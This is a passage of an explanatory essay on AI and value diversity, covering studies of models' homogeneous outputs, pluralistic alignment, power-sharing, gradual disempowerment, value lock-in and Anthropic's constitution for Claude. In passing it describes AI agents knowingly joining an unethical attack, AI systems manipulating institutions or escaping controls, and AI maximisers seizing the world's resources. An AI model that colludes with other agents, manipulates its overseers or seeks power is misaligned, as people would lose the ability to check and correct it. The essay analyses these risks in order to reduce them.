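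In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that comparison with unrelated pairs is too easy a test. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their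 typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

The two research teams also disagree about the study's best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, they saw two groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. It found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, and many other metaphors were rarer still. When they tested newer models on 12 topics, the answers about time were among the least varied.

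It is also unclear whether people would do any better, since they have compared time to a river for millennia. Neither study includes a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot with paid volunteers, but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. If so, researchers may find it increasingly hard to measure how varied people's own ideas are.

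Neither study measured whether models make the same mistakes. Two models could choose the same metaphor and still disagree about whether a plan is dangerous. The panel of four AI judges that was worth about 1.5 independent ones is more direct evidence that models share mistakes, so someone who consults 25 models shouldn't count them as 25 independent checks.

Jiang and colleagues also found a way that training could make models more alike. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or thought several answers were about equally good. A model trained on such scores may learn to prefer one answer where people would have been happy with several. Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper in which Doshi and Hauser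 found that generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the variety of what they produced collectively.

A variety of values helps only if people and AI systems also act on the problems they notice. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that it was unethical and joined in anyway. A critic who depends on the group for information or approval may do the same, so it helps if critics have some power of their own.

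### Building many views into AI systems

One response is to make AI systems represent more views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of this. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, 30% oppose a ban, and 10% want a compromise.

| Form | What the system does | In the example | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
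| Overton | Presents all reasonable answers | Explains the case for each of the three positions | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and a weak view may look as well supported as a strong one |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a chosen perspective | Argues as a shopkeeper or a cyclist would, when a user asks for that | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and the system may stereotype people |
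| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Supports a ban in 60% of its answers | Someone must choose the population, and harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them |

"Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The three forms suit different uses. A distributional system could help test a survey, but it would be a poor choice for a customer helpline because its answers would vary from call to call.

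When a system has to make one decision for everyone, it needs some way of combining people's views. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If person i rates an option jᵢ and there are n people, the option's score is

( (1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the score gives to the worst-off. At α = 0 the score is the plain average, as α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very large α it is close to the lowest rating. Suppose three people rate one option 10, 10 and 1, and rate another 6 each. The first option wins by 7 to 6 under the plain average, but loses by about 4.6 to 6 under the geometric mean. Whoever sets α therefore makes a moral choice for everyone. Under the plain average, one fanatic who reports a rating of 1,000 can outvote everybody else.

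Ordinary training to follow instructions and suit people's preferences seems to reduce distributional pluralism in models. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with international opinion surveys before and after this training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is based on KL divergence and is zero when each answer is equally common in both groups.

| Model | Distance from Japanese answers, before and after | Distance from US answers, before and after |
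|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.40 and 0.55 | 0.37 and 0.53 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.33 and 0.51 | 0.36 and 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.40 and 0.42 |

The distance between the models' answers and people's answers grew in every comparison with a national survey, although GPT-3 moved closer to people on a separate personality test. Even before this training, each model's answers were further from both the Japanese and the American answers than those were from each other, a distance of 0.26. The models are old, and Sorensen and colleagues call the evidence initial.

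Later work has tried to reverse the effect, with mixed results. Modular Pluralism, a method from 2024, combines a general model with several smaller ones that each represent a community. *VITAL* (2025) tested it on health questions and found that prompting a model covered more views than Modular Pluralism did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views.

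A score for diversity is also a proxy, and developers could overoptimise it like any other. In the experiments on metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of how widely the answers spread rose from 44 to 120, but the number of distinct ideas, weighted by how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. A developer who rewarded the wider spread might get mostly new wording. The prompt did make the most common idea less dominant, as its share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%.

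Scores based on a system's final answers can also fail to show which values it applied. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed the decision processes of different organisations. In one area of work, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed those processes. Some tests also replace people with simulations. The PERSONA dataset, for example, uses 1,500 artificial users, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A model could satisfy all of them and still misrepresent the real people they stand for.

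Developers can use several measures, examine how a model reaches its answers, and ask people whether it has represented them fairly. These steps make a score harder to game, but the developer still controls it. A single system that can voice many views may expose people to a wider range of opinion, but whoever controls the system decides which views to include.

### Dividing power

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose spreading that control more widely. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on one ethics, which they call the axiom of rational convergence. In their view, societies hold together because laws, institutions and customs let people live with disagreement. Legislators with opposed values, for example, can pass laws together because they follow the same procedures.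 Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a many-coloured quilt.

They recommend four design principles for AI:

- *Contextual grounding*: a system should know about its setting, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for technical support.
- *Community customisation*: communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
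- *Continual adaptation*: systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- *Polycentric governance*: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority, so that no one body decides everything.

Leibo and colleagues expect that some people and some AI systems will always seek power. They worry most about one of them, or a close coalition, succeeding. They would therefore put more effort into institutions that can check powerful agents, and less into perfecting the values of any single agent.

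Critics might call this relativism, since it seems to leave no standard for judging a community's norms. Leibo and colleagues reply that people can rigorously study which institutions prevent violent conflict, whatever values the communities hold. They also accept widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. But their proposal doesn't require their further claim that standards of factual evidence depend on culture as much as other norms do. People can divide power without believing this, and a community's customs don't determine whether a new AI system will escape its controls.

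Their account is most convincing for people, who have roughly comparable abilities and need one another. It is less clear what would check an AI system that could manipulate the institutions around it. Leibo and colleagues propose designing decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. This is a good aim, but they don't explain how to achieve it.

Power can also be less widely divided than the number of AI systems suggests. A million copies of one model may share a flaw and pursue the same objective. Separate agents can work together, as the Hugging Face agents did.

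Dividing power among several maximisers does not protect anyone who has no power. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and between them they could seize all 100 units of the world's resources. A war would destroy 20 units and give each an even chance of winning the other 80. Each would get 40 units on average by fighting, so both would prefer any agreement that gave them more than 40. People would get nothing whether the two AIs fought or made peace.

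Diminishing returns would make peace between AIs easier. If each AI valued resources by their square root, it would value a 50% chance of 80 units the same as a certain 20, so it would accept any share above 20 rather than fight. People would still get nothing unless they could defend some resources or offer something in return. Protecting them would require a limit on what any agent may do to others, such as a rule against taking what belongs to a third party, and someone strong enough to enforce it.

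### Competition as an optimiser

Competition can push a whole society towards one objective without anyone being in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control this way even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Their argument starts from two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to run them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy and pay for labour around 60%. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so they have reason to keep people reasonably content.

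If AI systems can do most jobs better and at lower cost, these reasons weaken. AI can work without rest, firms can copy it quickly, and no minimum wage applies to it. Firms that insist on careful human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the change. A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies has less need to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people can't rely on the state or culture to counteract these changes.

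A simple model shows how competition can wear away a value. Suppose firms with 90% of a market keep a costly protection for people and grow by 2% a year, while the other firms drop it and grow by 5%.

| Years | Share of firms that keep the protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 3% |

No firm in this example changes its mind or wants to harm anyone. Growth multiplies each group's starting share by e^(ct), where t is the number of years and c is a constant that depends on the group's growth rate. The same formula describes the agent that maximised λ times its proxy reward minus its KL divergence, with λ in place of t. Doubling the length of the competition is therefore like doubling the optimisation pressure on a proxy, which here is growth.

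Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people get richer but have less and less say over what the economy does. In a more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very productive.

Some values survive competition because they help those who hold them. Free and tolerant societies, for example, attract talented people. Carlsmith cites the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the American atomic bomb instead of for the Nazis. But this advantage depends on talented people being useful. If machines did the research, a government would gain less by treating scientists well, so the benefits of tolerance might fade when people most needed them.

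Rules that apply to every competitor are a better answer. If a law made all the firms in the example keep the protection, they would all grow at the same rate and the careful firms would keep their 90%. Labour and safety laws already work this way. But the rule must also cover rivals in other countries, and each country would like the others to carry the burden. Leibo and colleagues point to this free-rider problem in collective work on AI safety, and to how hard it is to get enough countries to start. An authority strong enough to bind everyone would solve both problems, but it would also be the kind of concentrated power that the quilt is meant to prevent.

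Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like theirs for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism of their timing is fair, because unrest or economic collapse could slow AI development. But it gives less reason to expect a good outcome, since a collapse could also do great harm.

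### Keeping values open to revision

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future and nobody can change those values. A dictator with obedient AI systems could cause this, as could an unstoppable AI pursuing its own goals. Lock-in is a problem because the values might be wrong, even if they seem admirable today.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that people are now mistaken about some important value. If they lock in their current view, there is a 30% chance that they will be mistaken forever. Now suppose they leave the question open, and each later generation has a 20% chance of correcting a mistaken view and a 2% chance of abandoning a correct one. In the long run, people will be mistaken 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2), or about 9%, of the time. But if the chance of abandoning a correct view is 10%, they will be mistaken about 33% of the time, which is slightly worse than with lock-in.

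Leaving people room to revise their values helps only if their revisions are more likely to improve those values than to corrupt them. Free discussion, evidence and experience of other ways of life should make improvement more likely, while propaganda and manipulation by AI systems would make it less likely. It also helps to have values spread among many people and AI systems, because others can rediscover a neglected value only if someone still holds it.

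Even if many people and AI systems hold different values, the world can gradually become locked into a course that is hard to change. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, even if nobody planned it. Past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed, partly because they relied on people to keep them running. A state that relied on machines instead might survive such failures.

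AI developers now have to decide how firmly to fix their systems' values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude may not always live up to it.

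Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's comparison of this refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution counts a global takeover by AI systems, or by a group of people that might include Anthropic staff, among the worst possible outcomes. Its highest priority is that Claude not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, which keeps the model's values open to revision.

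The duty to refuse is a side constraint, so it doesn't require Claude to prevent every concentration of power in the world. Claude still has to recognise which uses of power are illegitimate, and a person could divide an illegitimate project into tasks that each look harmless.

Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling Anthropic's document a constitution may obscure who has power over the model and who is accountable for it. A national constitution usually binds the government, but Anthropic wrote this one, trains the model on it and can change it. If millions of people use the same model, one company's choices affect all of them, even if the company is sincerely committed to dividing power.

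Public consultation doesn't fully solve the problem of keeping many values, because it can leave out some of those that people most need to negotiate. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic drew up a constitution for an AI model from statements on which members of the public voted. It left out statements that divided groups of voters, including one that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

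Whoever writes a constitution for an AI must also decide how hard it should be to change. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi says that the United States Constitution draws some of its strength from being difficult to amend, but that it is far too early to make Claude's so, since it is at best a second draft. Societies face the same problem. If people can change every rule, they can also vote to prevent future changes, so a society that wants to avoid lock-in may have to make a few rules, such as those on free elections, harder to change than the rest.

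### What people with other values are owed

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that people should treat those with different values, including some AI systems, better than a paperclip maximiser ("Clippy") would. A utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with the most efficient form of pleasure would, like Clippy, want to use everyone's atoms for that purpose. Carlsmith thinks decent people are different because they give other agents' wishes some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if they like things that seem pointless.

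He relies on boundaries, such as those around people's bodies, homes and property, rather than giving every wish equal weight. A view that just added up everyone's preferences would have to count a sadist's wish to see others suffer. Within their own boundaries, people may do things that others consider a waste, such as collecting stamps or watching bad television. A neighbour has no right to force them to spend their time better, even if the neighbour has the power to do so.

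His main example is a group of kind, honest and law-abiding people who like paperclips and spend their spare money filling their garages with them. Most liberals would say this is their own business. Carlsmith then supposes that the group works so hard and so well that it gradually comes to own most of the world's wealth, without breaking a law or cheating anyone. At the growth rates in the earlier example, 5% a year for the group's wealth and 2% for everyone else's, a group that began with 1% of all wealth would own half after about 160 years. Other people would keep homes and resources that are ample by today's standards, but most of the future's resources would become paperclips.

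Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have. People may use force to defend themselves against an invader. They may also compete with the paperclip-lovers, by trying to settle empty territory first or by persuading them to like something else, but they may not attack them just for having different tastes. If a difference in values were enough to justify violence, there would be no peace until everyone had the same values.

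One objection is that some values don't deserve to survive. Carlsmith agrees that nobody may torture a child, even in private at home, and he would extend the same protection to digital minds that can suffer. The reason for intervening is that the torturer harms someone else, which stamp collectors and peaceful paperclip-lovers don't do. This distinction leaves many cases unsettled, such as how much control parents should have over their children or how far a government may tax the rich. Carlsmith also accepts that the distinction isn't neutral, since it reflects values that not every agent will share.

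Diversity is a poor goal to pursue above everything else. A system that maximised the variety of values would have a reason to keep slavery going somewhere and to stop people from persuading one another. A constraint against taking over other people's lives, by contrast, allows values to disappear when people freely give them up, and it doesn't protect practices that require victims.

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to AI systems whose wishes matter morally. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should carry out what all of humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky includes everyone, not just the AI's programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith asks why fairness should stop at human beings if people already share the world with AI systems whose wishes matter. If different values were a reason to exclude these systems, they would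 also be a reason to exclude many people. He doesn't think a system has to be conscious to deserve some consideration, though he admits that this makes it hard to say which systems deserve it.

Critics may reply that tolerating AI systems is dangerous, because a powerful system might not return the tolerance. Carlsmith's proposal covers only peaceful systems that respect other people's boundaries, but a system could behave peacefully only until it no longer had to. He accepts that tolerant societies need the strength to defend themselves. He also thinks there may be a period when people and AI systems have roughly comparable power, and that a fair offer could then give those systems a reason to cooperate. The offer would appeal most to a system that gets quickly diminishing returns from additional resources.

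Carlsmith says that respect for boundaries may not be enough for even a minimally good future. Everyone could obey the law and keep their property while love, joy and perhaps consciousness disappeared. To prevent this, some of those who care about these things must have enough power to preserve them.
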